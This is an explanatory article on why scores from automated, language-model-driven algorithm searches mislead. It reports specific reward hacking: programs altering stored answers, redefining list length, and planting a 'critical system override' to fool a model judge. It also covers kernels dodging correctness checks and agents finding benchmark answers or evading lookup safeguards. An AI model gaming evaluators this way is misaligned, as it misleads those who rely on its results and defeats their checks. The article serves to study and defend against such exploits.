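A candidate can also score well by containing the answers to the test. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes searches for better agent harnesses, the programs that surround a language model and control how it works. The tasks were to complete code so that it functioned and resisted attack. One search reported a perfect score on its 30 tasks, up from the original harness's 46.7 out of 100, but the paper presents this as a failure. In runs with another search method, the researchers repeatedly found harnesses with the pattern of crashes in the search tasks hard-coded into them.

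Agents with more freedom can look for the answers. NIST reports that agents on a popular bug-fixing benchmark found information about later versions of the code in the project's history. When the company Scale AI blocked models' access to a website that hosts many benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%.

A program may raise its score by changing the correct answer that its output is checked against. FunSearch's evaluator kept this answer in memory to compare it with each program's output. Alexander Novikov, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch located the stored answer and altered it to make it easier to match. Other programs changed the evaluator's inputs or returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected real numbers.

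One AlphaEvolve user told Bäuerle and colleagues about a program that created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length" for it. An evaluator that checks the length of such a list gets whatever number the program defines. This works even though AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, because the returned list includes its own code for reporting length.

In CloudCast, a standard test task, programs plan how to copy data between cloud providers as cheaply as possible. The score is 1 / (1 + cost in dollars). Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) report in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* that programs that didn't exploit the evaluator levelled off at about 0.01, a cost of $99, while those that did typically scored above 0.015, a cost below $66. They found the exploits by reading the programs. One program searched for the functions evaluating it so that it could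 test different plans on them and return the best.

The plans from such a program may really be cheap in the simulation, but the program would be useless to a customer, whose system doesn't contain the evaluator.

### Speed-ups that were not real

Speed measurements also have faults. In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The company reported that the system sped up 186 of 250 tasks by a median factor of 1.52, and some operations by a factor of 50 or more.

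Import AI (2025) recounts that a Twitter user soon examined some of the kernels and found they were bogus. The company confirmed this in a statement quoted in Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases, and other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana AI apologised, strengthened the evaluator and said it was revising its paper and results. An outsider could find the fault only because the company had published the kernels as well as their scores.

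Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists the common exploits on the benchmark that Sakana AI used. In one, the kernel does nothing. The evaluator runs a reference program to get the correct answer, then runs the candidate and reads its output from the same region of memory. If the reference answer is still there, the empty kernel passes the correctness check and runs extremely fast. In other cases, the program calls an existing library for the computation, or contains a new kernel that it never uses.

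Candidates can also exploit flaws in how the evaluator measures running time. A main program usually sends work to the graphics processor and continues without waiting for it to finish. If the evaluator stops timing as soon as the work is sent, a candidate can improve its score by moving more of its work to the graphics processor, where it isn't timed. If the evaluator times several runs on identical inputs, a candidate can also improve its score by storing the first answer and returning it in later runs.

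### Language models as judges

Some evaluators use a language model to judge what ordinary code can't easily measure. Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable answers from cheap models among the weaknesses that AlphaEvolve exploited. A reader's comment under Tao's post quotes an example from their paper, a logic puzzle in which a less capable model played a character with rules about how to answer. AlphaEvolve earned a perfect score by evolving a question that contained a "critical system override" and an instruction for the character to tell the truth.

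An evaluator can also be misled by false descriptions included in a candidate. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system that generated programming puzzles that were supposed to cover every combination of ten skills. One language model wrote the puzzles, and another labelled the skills each required. In an experiment that began with only three puzzles, the first model started adding comments claiming that the puzzle needed particular skills, even when the code was simple and unrelated. The labelling model copied these claims, so the collection seemed to become very diverse. The researchers solved this by showing the labelling model the code without the comments.

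In Rainbow Teaming, a search for prompts that make a model give unsafe answers, some prompts caused the judge to classify safe answers as unsafe. The researchers switched to a judge that compares answers with each other instead of scoring each one separately. They found it more resistant to such prompts, but the account gives no figures.

### How one exploit takes over a search

An exploit can spoil the rest of an evolutionary search, not just one result as it would in a one-off comparison, because high-scoring programs become the parents of new ones.

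The simpler search systems that Sakarvadia and colleagues built show how quickly this can happen. Each keeps 15 programs, drops the worst whenever a new one comes in, and uses one of three rules to choose parents. Suppose that one exploiting program joins 14 honest ones. Suppose also that each new program has one parent, that all its descendants inherit the exploit, and that no honest program matches its score. The expected results are then:

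| Rule for choosing the parent | Chance that the exploit is the next parent | Average number of new programs until all 15 use the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 100% | 14 |
| By rank: the best half the time, the second a quarter, and so on | 50% | 16 |
| In proportion to score: exploit 0.015, others 0.01 | 10% | 37 |
| In proportion to score: exploit 10¹⁰, others 2.6 | almost 100% | 14 |

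Even with the approximate CloudCast scores in the third row, the programs that don't exploit the evaluator disappear after a few dozen new candidates. If only half of an exploiting program's descendants inherit the exploit, this takes twice as long.

Many systems divide their programs into separate groups, called islands, to keep some variety. This slows the spread of an exploit but doesn't stop it, because the systems regularly copy the highest-scoring programs between islands. An exploit can also spread through the prompt. In the experiments in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026), OpenEvolve's prompts included the three highest-scoring programs. The prompt may therefore present an exploit as an example of success even when the language model is revising a program that doesn't use it.

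An exploit can cause a search to discard a legitimate program. In one long run from the work on the KV cache, the program with the best score at step 1,073 used a genuine rule for ranking entries. By step 1,264, a second exploit had the best score, and the search had discarded the earlier program. The researchers reported that program as their result, but with a single run they couldn't tell whether it was a lucky find. A designer who stores every candidate can at least rescore them all with a repaired evaluator and restart from the best legitimate one.

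When honest attempts mostly fail, an exploit that takes no effort can stall a search even if it scores poorly. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes training a language model, through rewards, to carry out machine learning tasks. On difficult tasks, the model sometimes shuffled the sample answer file supplied with the task and submitted it. The reward quickly levelled off at a very low value.

### Stricter arithmetic

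Tao recommends that evaluators use exact arithmetic, which works with fractions or symbols instead of rounded numbers, or interval arithmetic, which calculates a range guaranteed to contain the true value. With exact arithmetic, the clustered polygon fails because its distances are only nearly equal. Interval arithmetic can prove that two circles don't overlap, but it can't prove that two distances are equal, since overlapping ranges may contain different values. A designer without exact coordinates could require a minimum distance between the polygon's vertices. That would rule out the clusters but could still allow other polygons whose distances are only nearly equal.

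Where some uncertainty is unavoidable, the evaluator can assume the worst case. The moving sofa problem is to find the largest flat shape that can be moved around a right-angled corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve represented each shape's movement as positions at a list of moments, so a shape could have cut through a wall between two of them. The evaluator therefore counted only the parts of the shape that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. AlphaEvolve still rediscovered the optimal shape, Gerver's sofa, and found new shapes for variants of the problem, including a three-dimensional one.

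This is good evidence that a strict evaluator can still allow good results. It also simplified part of the setup. When a problem required a grid of test points, the researchers could let AlphaEvolve choose how fine to make it, provided the score allowed for the largest error the grid could cause. The main drawback is the human work needed to design an evaluator without loopholes, which Tao describes as a "non-trivial amount". Exact calculations can also be much slower, which leaves time for fewer candidates.

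### Isolating the scoring code

Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve users to keep the scoring code in a separate file that the language model can't see. It also recommends rejecting programs that contain commands for inspecting other code or accessing the operating system, and checking that only the permitted blocks of a program have changed.

Hiding the file would probably not have stopped the CloudCast exploit, which searched at runtime for functions with generic names such as "eval" and "runner". Banning the commands for inspecting other code might have stopped it, but a list of banned commands blocks only the methods that someone has thought of, and it can exclude programs that use the same commands legitimately.

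Rules about which code may change also need enforcement. OpenEvolve marks the editable blocks, but according to the KV cache paper it didn't enforce the marks when a language model replied with edits, and its default prompt didn't mention them.

A stronger form of isolation is to run candidates in a separate environment. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), where agents try to improve a harness, the scoring code stays outside the agents' environment. The agents can read test results but can write only to the harness and their own workspace. This protects the evaluator, but it doesn't stop agents from finding answers on the internet. Some tasks require web searches, so the benchmark's designers couldn't turn off web access. They added a safeguard against looking up answers, and then had to deal with attempts to get around it.

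Isolation doesn't help against outputs that the evaluator scores incorrectly. The clustered polygon would pass even if the scoring code ran on a separate machine. The list with a false length is easier to deal with, since the evaluator can accept only plain numbers and text and count the items itself.

### Repeated runs and fresh inputs

Google Cloud suggests running each program twice on the same input and rejecting it if the outputs differ. The startup Wafer, which tests kernels written by language models, describes a kernel that used more of a certain kind of memory than it was allowed, so part of its result depended on whatever was stored beyond the limit. An exact comparison between two runs caught this fault, which a comparison with the correct answer could miss if it allowed for small errors.

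The check doubles the number of correctness runs, though the evaluator can save time by applying it only to the leading candidates. It also rejects legitimate programs that make random choices unless the evaluator fixes their random seed. A correct kernel may fail an exact comparison because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and the order affects rounding. The check also misses programs that return stored answers, because their output is the same every time.

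Testing candidates on fresh inputs exposes stored answers. Google Cloud recommends using fixed random seeds during the search, so that scores are repeatable, and then testing the winners on held-out data. Until that test, a candidate can score well by storing answers to the fixed inputs. Drawing new inputs for every candidate prevents this but makes the scores noisier.

### A critique before the search begins

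Searching for loopholes before a run takes little time compared with several days of computing. The AlphaEvolve interface that Bäuerle and colleagues studied includes a critique agent, a language model that compares each new setup with a list of known exploits that the AlphaEvolve team compiled during development. Users can also test their evaluator on a small scale and view pictures of the results before starting the full search.

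Users found the critique helpful, and the researchers describe it as effective at identifying common exploits. Exploits still commonly emerged during the search. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The study has no comparison group without the critique agent, so it doesn't show how many exploits the agent prevented. A list of known patterns is also likely to miss the more inventive exploits, such as the redefined length. Users had to catch those in their trial runs.

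### Limits on plausible scores

An evaluator can also exclude implausibly high scores. Sakarvadia and colleagues excluded CloudCast programs that scored above 0.015. They based this limit on the scores of programs they had already seen, not on a proof that higher scores are impossible. It therefore misses exploits that score below it, and would also exclude a legitimate program that scored above it. They applied the limit after the searches had finished, by which time exploiting programs could already have served as parents.

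For some problems, a designer can prove what the limit should be. Ishibashi and colleagues used the task of placing 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of the radii is as large as possible. The circles' total area can't exceed the area of the square, so π × the sum of r² is at most 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the radii is then at most

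√(26 × the sum of r²) ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.877

Any higher score must come from a fault. Ishibashi and colleagues excluded scores above 3 in some of their experiments, which by this calculation removes no valid results. But the best valid scores are about 2.636, so an exploit that scored 2.7 would not have been excluded.

Hardware sets a similar limit on speed. Suppose a kernel has to read and write a table of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, at four bytes each. That is 134 million bytes in total, which takes at least 67 microseconds on a chip that moves 2 trillion bytes per second. If the evaluator reports 10 microseconds, the kernel can't have done the work.

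A limit on the speed-up would be less reliable, because the original program may be very inefficient. For example, Sakana AI reported a speed-up of at least 50 times for multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. For n×n matrices, skipping the zeros cuts the number of multiplications from about n³ to n², so a very large speed-up is possible without any exploit. When a candidate exceeds an empirical limit, the safest response is to bar it from becoming a parent until someone has inspected it.

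### A second agent that inspects candidates

A person would take too long to read every candidate, but another language model can do it. Ishibashi and colleagues built this check into Vesper, a search system in which coding agents write the candidates. After the evaluator scores a program, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. If the agent flags a program, Vesper doesn't allow it to become a parent for new candidates.

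They tested Vesper on the circle problem with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2-Codex and the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. The cheaper model did the inspections in both cases. Each search had a budget of 40 million tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. In some searches the agents could consult a database of earlier attempts. The table shows averages over two runs, except for the best scores, which come from the better run. The best scores for searches without inspection exclude anything above 3.

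| Model | Database | Programs flagged | Programs written with inspection | Programs written without | Best score with inspection | Best score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | 16.6% | 568 | 742 | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | 7.8% | 338 | 452 | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | yes | 0% | 87 | 90 | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | no | 0% | 101 | 110 | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

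Inspection removed the worst exploits. Without it, the stronger model's searches reported scores above 10 billion. But it didn't lead to better legitimate programs. Ishibashi and colleagues write that inspection improved the stronger model's results, but their table shows a tie in one comparison and a lower score in the other. With the cheaper model, scores were lower with inspection in both comparisons. They attribute this to the tokens spent on inspection, which left fewer for new programs. However, the number of programs fell by only 3% and 8%, so chance may explain more of the difference.

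Exploits did little harm in the searches without inspection, even though a single exploit could become the parent of most new programs on an island. Vesper draws 70% of parents from the top fifth of an island, and an island holds at most five programs. A likely reason for the small effect is that the problem was too easy for the stronger model. It matched AlphaEvolve's result after about 3.9 million tokens, a tenth of the budget, so an exploit that appeared later had little progress left to prevent. Inspection could make more difference on a problem that needs steady improvement throughout the run, but this experiment doesn't test that.

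The flagged programs are stronger evidence that better models produce more exploits. The cheaper model might have overlooked exploits in its own programs, but its searches without inspection also produced no impossible scores. This evidence covers only one task and two models, but NIST cites similar results from tests with impossible tasks, where more capable models generally cheated more often. A designer who switches to a stronger model should check the evaluator again, even if it caused no trouble with the previous model.

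The inspecting agent can make mistakes too, and the experiment didn't measure how many legitimate programs it rejected or how many exploits it missed. The agent is also a language model acting as a judge, so comments in a candidate's code might mislead it, as they did in ACES. Removing the comments before inspection is an easy precaution.

Frontis-MA1 used a similar inspection, but before running the code. If the judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, detected an exploit, the program never ran and received a reward of −0.5. This saves computation and keeps the program away from the evaluator, but the judge cannot use evidence from running it. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a language model to write kernels, instead relied on strict fixed rules, such as a ban on copying the reference program. Fixed rules take almost no computation to apply and comments in the code cannot influence them, but they catch only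 exploits that someone has already seen.

For the circle problem, checking scores against the provable limit of 2.877 would have excluded those in the billions without using any tokens. With GPT-5.2-Codex, inspection reduced the number of programs by about a quarter. Inspection is easier to justify for a task like CloudCast, where nobody knows the best possible score and an exploit can look like a good result.

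## Selecting the best of many on a noisy score

Even with a sound evaluator and no exploits, the winner's score usually overstates its true performance. Every measured score depends partly on luck, such as which instances are in the training set and which random choices a program makes during a run. A search keeps the candidate with the best score, and lucky candidates are overrepresented among the top scores.

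*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect, also known as the winner's curse, in business decisions. In the paper's simplest example, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

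### How far the winner's score is off

Automated searches compare far more than three options. Suppose the delivery company tests 1,000 routing programs that are equally good. On a single instance, a program's result differs from its true average by a random error with a standard deviation of 10%. Averaging over 20 instances reduces this to 10/√20, or 2.24%. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring program therefore looks 2.24 × 3.24, or about 7%, better than it is, and the company would report a 7% improvement even though no program is better than the others.

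| Equally good candidates | Overstatement with 20 instances | With 100 instances | With 2,000 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 7.2% | 3.2% | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 9.8% | 4.4% | 1.0% |

Increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to 100,000 makes the overstatement only about a third larger, while using 100 times as many instances cuts it to a tenth. The overstatement disappears if the score is exact and measures the final product itself, as with the circle packings in the previous section.

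The calculation assumes that the candidates' errors are independent, as they would be if each ran on its own random instances. Usually all candidates run on the same instances. If those are easy, every candidate scores well, and this shared luck doesn't affect which one wins. If the errors of any two candidates have correlation ρ, the winner's overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, it falls from 7.2% to 3.6%. Easy instances still raise the absolute scores, so the company should run its old program on the same instances and report the difference.

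If all programs in a long search share the same 20 training instances, a program that happens to suit those instances passes that advantage on to its descendants. Repeating the runs doesn't reveal this problem, because it only averages out the program's own random choices.

For the same reason, it is best to spread a fixed number of runs over as many instances as possible. Suppose the 10% error combines a standard deviation of 8% between instances with one of 6% between runs on the same instance. One run on each of 20 instances gives an error of 2.24%, while four runs on each of five instances give 3.8%.

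### How much of a lead is real

In practice, candidates also differ in quality. If a score is the true value plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions, then

expected true value − mean = (score − mean) × value variance / (value variance + error variance)

The fraction is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of value from score. That slope is always the covariance of value and score divided by the variance of the score, and here the covariance equals the variance of the value because the error is independent of the value.

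The table applies the formula to the best of 1,000 candidates, each scored on 20 instances, assuming independent errors. Candidates differ widely early in a search, but later most are small variations on one program.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true values | 10% | 1% |
| Standard deviation of errors | 2.24% | 2.24% |
| Share of a lead that is real | 95% | 17% |
| Winner's measured lead over the average | 33.2% | 7.9% |
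| Winner's expected true lead | 31.6% | 1.3% |

This agrees with a 2007 correction by Smith and Winkler, which reports that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Noise also worsens the program the company selects. With exact scores, the late search would have found a program 3.2% better than the average, but with noisy scores the expected improvement is only 1.3%.

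Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates in this way before using them. The company can estimate the error variance from how much results differ between instances, then subtract it from the variance of the scores to get the value variance. When all candidates have run on the same number of instances, the adjustment lowers expectations without changing the ranking, but it can change the ranking when the numbers differ. In the late search, a lead of 6% on five instances gives an expected true lead of 0.3%, while a lead of 4% on 50 instances gives 1.3%, so the second candidate is the better choice.

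### Which version of Goodhart's law this is

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a paper on British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. The usual modern wording of *Goodhart's law* is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four versions:

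- Regressional: selecting for a high score also selects for the error in it.
- Extremal: selection reaches unusual cases in which the score no longer tracks the goal.
- Causal: someone raises the score by a route that doesn't affect the goal, such as a teacher who changes the grades.
- Adversarial: another party with different goals takes advantage of the measure.

The winner's curse is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Many of the misleading proxies and exploits in the last two sections are closer to the extremal form, because the score was adequate for ordinary candidates but failed for those the search later found.

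Manheim and Garrabrant say the regressional version "cannot be avoided", since any inexact measure has it. With normally distributed errors, though, it is fairly mild. By the formula above, the expected true value rises in proportion to the score, so selecting harder always helps, but the expected true value improves by less than the score does.

### When selecting harder gains nothing

Thomas and Kwa (2023) show in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that this conclusion depends on the shape of the error distribution. In a normal distribution, extreme values become rare very quickly. Fewer than 1% of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean reach five. A very high score therefore most likely comes from a fairly high value combined with a fairly high error. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, extreme values are much less rare, and a very high score most likely comes from a single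 huge error, in which case the candidate's true value is no better than average.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give a precise version. Let V be the true value and X an error independent of it. If X is heavy-tailed, and large values of V are sufficiently rarer than large values of X, then

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

The left side is the average true value of candidates that score at least t. With a high enough threshold, it equals the average over all candidates, so selection achieves nothing. If X has light tails, like a normal distribution, and V has no upper limit, the left side instead grows without limit as t increases. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also proves that Goodhart's law depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal.

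A simple example shows the same pattern over a practical range. Suppose the candidates' true speeds have a standard deviation of 1%, and the timings are exact except for one candidate in 1,000. For that one, a timer fault raises the measured speed by a random amount between 50% and 5,000%.

| Candidates tested | Chance that no timing is faulty | Winner's expected true lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.5% |
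| 100 | 90% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.0% |

Beyond a certain point, testing more candidates makes the result worse. Averaging over instances doesn't help much if one faulty timing can dominate the average. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the problem, which is another argument for average utility. With 20 instances and utilities between 0 and 1, one faulty run can raise a candidate's score by at most 0.05.

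A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected to the word "catastrophic" because the outcome is only as bad as not selecting at all. This is true only if errors are independent of quality, an assumption that a reviewer of the post called implausible. Thomas and Kwa themselves point out that without independence, selection can do worse than a random choice, even if the scores are right on average.

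This can easily happen in algorithm design, because some programs are more erratic than others. Suppose 500 steady candidates have measurement errors of 1%, and 500 erratic ones are truly 2% worse and have errors of 4%. The best steady candidate will look about 3% better than the steady average. The best erratic one will look about 10% better, so it will almost always be selected, although it is worse than a candidate picked at random from all 1,000 would be on average. A designer can guard against this by recording how much each candidate's results vary and testing erratic leaders on extra instances.

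### How often tuning goes too far

The best measurements of how often noise misdirects a search come from machine learning. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed seven collections of tuning runs for learning algorithms. Each run recorded two error rates for every setting, one on the validation data that guided the search and one on separate test data. In this invented run, three settings take the lead in turn:

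| Leading setting | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 16% | 17% |
| Third | 14% | 18% |

The final gap of 4 percentage points between the two error rates is *meta-overfitting*. It makes the result look too good but does no harm if the search still picked the right setting. The harm is *overtuning*, the 1 point lost when the third setting replaced the second. Schneider and colleagues divide this loss by the largest improvement any leader achieved on the test data, here 3 points, which gives a relative overtuning of 0.33. A value above 1 means the search ended with a worse setting than its first.

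About 60% of the runs had no overtuning, 70% had less than 0.1, and about 10% had more than 1. These shares leave out the 38.5% of runs in which no leader improved on the first setting's test result by more than 0.001. Tuning may also have made results worse in some of those runs, so the true rate of harm is hard to state. The rates also varied between collections, from almost no overtuning in one to overtuning in more than half of the runs in two others.

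In the collection they studied most closely, overtuning became more likely as the search continued, but levelled off about three quarters of the way through 500 tests. The simplest way to score a setting is to test it once, on a fifth of the data. Testing it on each fifth in turn, and repeating this with five different divisions of the data, cut the odds of overtuning by 38% and its typical size by 39%. Having 5,000 data points instead of 500 cut the odds by nearly half. SMAC, the configurator that fits a statistical model, overtuned slightly more often than random search, but by about a quarter less when it did. Stopping the search early had only a small effect.

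Solver tuning faces the same problem, with instances in place of data points, although the rates may differ.

### New instances from the same source and from elsewhere

In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) compared five bin-packing heuristics evolved by language-model systems, three from FunSearch and two from EoH, with five hand-designed rules on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. They measured the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeded a theoretical minimum.

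FunSearch evolved one of its heuristics, FSW, on items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution. On new instances of this kind with 5,000 items, FSW used 0.69% too many bins. Best-Fit, a simple rule from the 1970s that puts each item into the fullest bin with room for it, used 4.14% too many. Over the 12 datasets, however, Best-Fit came first with an average excess of 5.85%, while FSW averaged 113.21%, more than twice the minimum number of bins. FSW came last on every dataset, including one whose item sizes followed a Weibull distribution with different parameters.

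FSW's advantage was real and carried over to new instances from the same source, so this is not the winner's curse. Held-out instances from that source would not have exposed the failure, which appears only on instances from elsewhere. A delivery company that tunes on summer addresses should therefore also test on winter ones. Specialisation can be worthwhile if the user's instances stay the same. Not every evolved heuristic was this narrow, and FS1, another from FunSearch, came second overall.

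Sim and colleagues also used irace to tune the constants in the evolved heuristics, with five instances for each. The tuning made FS1 worse even on the kinds of instances it had evolved for.

| Excess bins on four sets of similar instances | OR1 | OR2 | OR3 | OR4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-Fit | 5.81% | 6.06% | 5.37% | 4.94% |
| FS1 | 5.30% | 4.19% | 3.11% | 2.47% |
| FS1 after tuning | 5.71% | 6.06% | 5.54% | 5.16% |

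Tuning removed FS1's advantage over Best-Fit. The tuned version was slightly ahead on OR1, level on OR2 and slightly behind on OR3 and OR4. This probably happened because five instances were too few to tell good constants from lucky ones.

### A perfect score on a weak test suite

A score with no random noise can still depend on which cases the designer chose. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-ups in Positive Characteristic*, used AlphaEvolve on a geometry problem. Mathematicians smooth out the singular points of a shape, such as a place where a curve crosses itself, by repeating an operation called a blow-up. To prove that the process ends, they look for a ranking function, a number or list of numbers that keeps falling as the shape gets simpler. For an important class of shapes, nobody knows a ranking function that works in general.

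Bérczi scored each candidate function on 71 test singularities in a simplified simulation, counting a violation whenever the best rank so far failed to improve within five steps. After about a day, AlphaEvolve found a function with no violations. A further run produced a version that also had no violations and used whole-number ranks, which a proof would need. GPT-5.2 Pro then found a singularity outside the test suite on which this version failed. Bérczi added this counterexample and other difficult cases to the suite, bringing the total to 100, and within about four hours AlphaEvolve had found a new function with no violations.

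The new function may be right, and Bérczi conjectures that it generalises, but its perfect score is weak evidence for this. If a fixed function passes all of 100 random tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 3% of such cases. That bound doesn't apply here, because the search kept changing the function until it passed these tests. During the project, Bérczi treated an easy pass as a reason to add harder cases, and used plots of the ranks to notice when a perfect score was only the result of weak tests or a faulty scoring method.

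### Held-out instances

The simplest way to correct an overstated score is to test the winning algorithm on held-out instances. Its luck on the training instances doesn't carry over, so the new score is right on average, at least for instances from the same source.

This works only if the new scores don't influence the choice. If the company runs its ten best programs on 500 new instances and picks the winner, the winner's score is inflated again, though by less. The error is now 10/√500, or 0.45%, and the best of ten equally good programs would look 0.7% better than it is. To get an unbiased figure, the company needs a third set of instances. Gestrin and Seipp have no such figure for their evolved planning heuristic, because they chose it by its test results.

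Choosing the final setting on a separate dataset leaves less data for the search, and Schneider and colleagues cite a study in which this made the results worse. Algorithm designers can often avoid this problem by generating more instances, but a company with only 60 recorded mornings can't.

### More instances for the leaders

Racing, which configurators such as irace use to save time, also reduces the effect of noise. Return to the late search, where true values have a standard deviation of 1%, and suppose there are enough instances for every round to use new ones. The company can afford 20,000 runs for its 1,000 candidates. It could run each candidate on 20 instances, or it could proceed in three rounds:

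| Round | Candidates | New instances for each | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 2 | best 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 3 | best 10 | 500 | 5,000 |

With a single round of 20 instances each, the winner's expected true lead is 1.3%. With three rounds and the same number of runs, it is about 2.6%. The final score also overstates the winner's lead by less, about 0.3 percentage points compared with 6.6 for the single round.

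The truly best candidate still has less than a 40% chance of being among the 100 that survive the first round. The loss is limited because many of the survivors are nearly as good.

Noise can matter more than the choice of search method. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) examined searches for agent scaffolds, the code that organises a language model's calls and combines its answers. Because the evaluations varied so much by chance, every search method chose scaffolds that did worse than a majority vote among the model's answers. The paper proposes evaluation procedures that reduce this randomness while keeping the search affordable.

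### Evolving hard instances alongside the candidates

Held-out testing and racing give better estimates for the instances available, but they don't reveal weaknesses that those instances miss. Some systems therefore search for difficult instances while they search for algorithms. ASRO, from Ke, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, treats this as a game between solvers and generators, programs that produce instances. A language model writes both. In each of eight rounds, ASRO does the following:

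1. It runs all the solvers on instances from all the generators and records how far each solver's results are from a reference solution.
2. It calculates a mixture of solvers and a mixture of generators such that neither side could do better by changing its mixture.
3. It searches for a new solver that does well against the generator mixture, and a new generator that is hard for the solver mixture.
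4. It adds both to the collection, so that later solvers still have to cope with earlier difficulties.

In bin packing, for example, one generator produced items that seemed easy to pack at first but left awkward gaps later. In response, ASRO produced a solver that accepted a looser fit early to avoid those gaps.

Ke and colleagues compared ASRO with EoH, which used the same kind of program search but drew its training instances from a fixed source. The figures are average gaps to the reference solutions.

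| Test instances | EoH | ASRO |
|---|---|---|
| Bin packing, item sizes as in EoH's training | 1.56% | 1.20% |
| Bin packing, hard instances with small items first | 40.02% | 12.45% |
| Travelling salesman, random cities as in training | 0.27% | 0.05% |
| Travelling salesman, more than 1,000 cities | 4.20% | 3.00% |
| Vehicle routing, the varied collection X | 25.71% | 13.65% |

ASRO did better than EoH even on the kinds of instances that EoH had trained on, so its robustness didn't reduce its ordinary performance. ASRO needs more computation, but Ke and colleagues report that it also did better when both methods had the same time. Training EoH on a fixed mixture of layouts, such as clusters, grids and rings, gave part of the improvement and is much simpler to set up than ASRO.

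On several standard travelling-salesman problems, ASRO's tours came out slightly shorter than the best known ones. Those are proven optimal, so the difference suggests a small measurement error, probably because the official lengths use rounded distances.

Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri (2026), in *MOSAIC*, report a smaller benefit from evolving the instances. Their system sorts instances into a grid by features such as how the cities are spaced, and keeps a specialist heuristic for each cell. It evolves new instances to separate pairs of heuristics, then uses held-out instances to select a small portfolio of heuristics. On travelling-salesman problems with 200 cities, the best of MOSAIC's top five heuristics had an average gap of 14.06%, compared with 15.28% for the next best method. In a related test, keeping the instances fixed raised the average gap from 9.57% to 10.24%, an increase of 7%,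 while replacing the grid with an ordinary population raised it by 37%. Most of MOSAIC's advantage therefore seems to come from parts of the system other than evolving the instances.

Hard instances can also be unrealistic. A generator might produce address lists that no delivery company will ever receive, and the search would then select algorithms that handle those lists but perform worse on ordinary ones, as with any worst-case score. ASRO limits this risk by always including some instances from a fixed, ordinary source during training.

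### Independent sampling at equal cost

Since the best of many attempts improves with the number of attempts, a comparison between search methods is fair only if each gets the same resources. For language-model searches, researchers usually measure resources by the number of programs produced. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) shows that this favours evolutionary search over repeatedly asking the model for a new program and keeping the best.

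An evolutionary system's prompts include existing programs, so each new program used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens. An independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000 because its prompt needs only the task description. About six independent programs can therefore be written with the tokens used for one evolved program. If scores were normally distributed, making 6,000 attempts instead of 1,000 would raise the expected best score from 3.24 to about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean.

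Oved and colleagues replayed 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks, all with GPT-5-mini, and compared them with up to 8,000 independent samples per task. They excluded programs that exploited the evaluator. This made the most difference in a scheduling task, where one system's apparent advantage fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02. With equal numbers of tokens, evolution was no more than 5% better than independent sampling in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, including one where it was slightly worse.

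Evolution was ahead by 23% to 28% in the other three combinations, all of which involved the Heilbronn problem. The goal in this problem is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues explain that good solutions to it can be improved repeatedly, so editing an existing program continues to help. Repeating the two mathematical tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same split between them.

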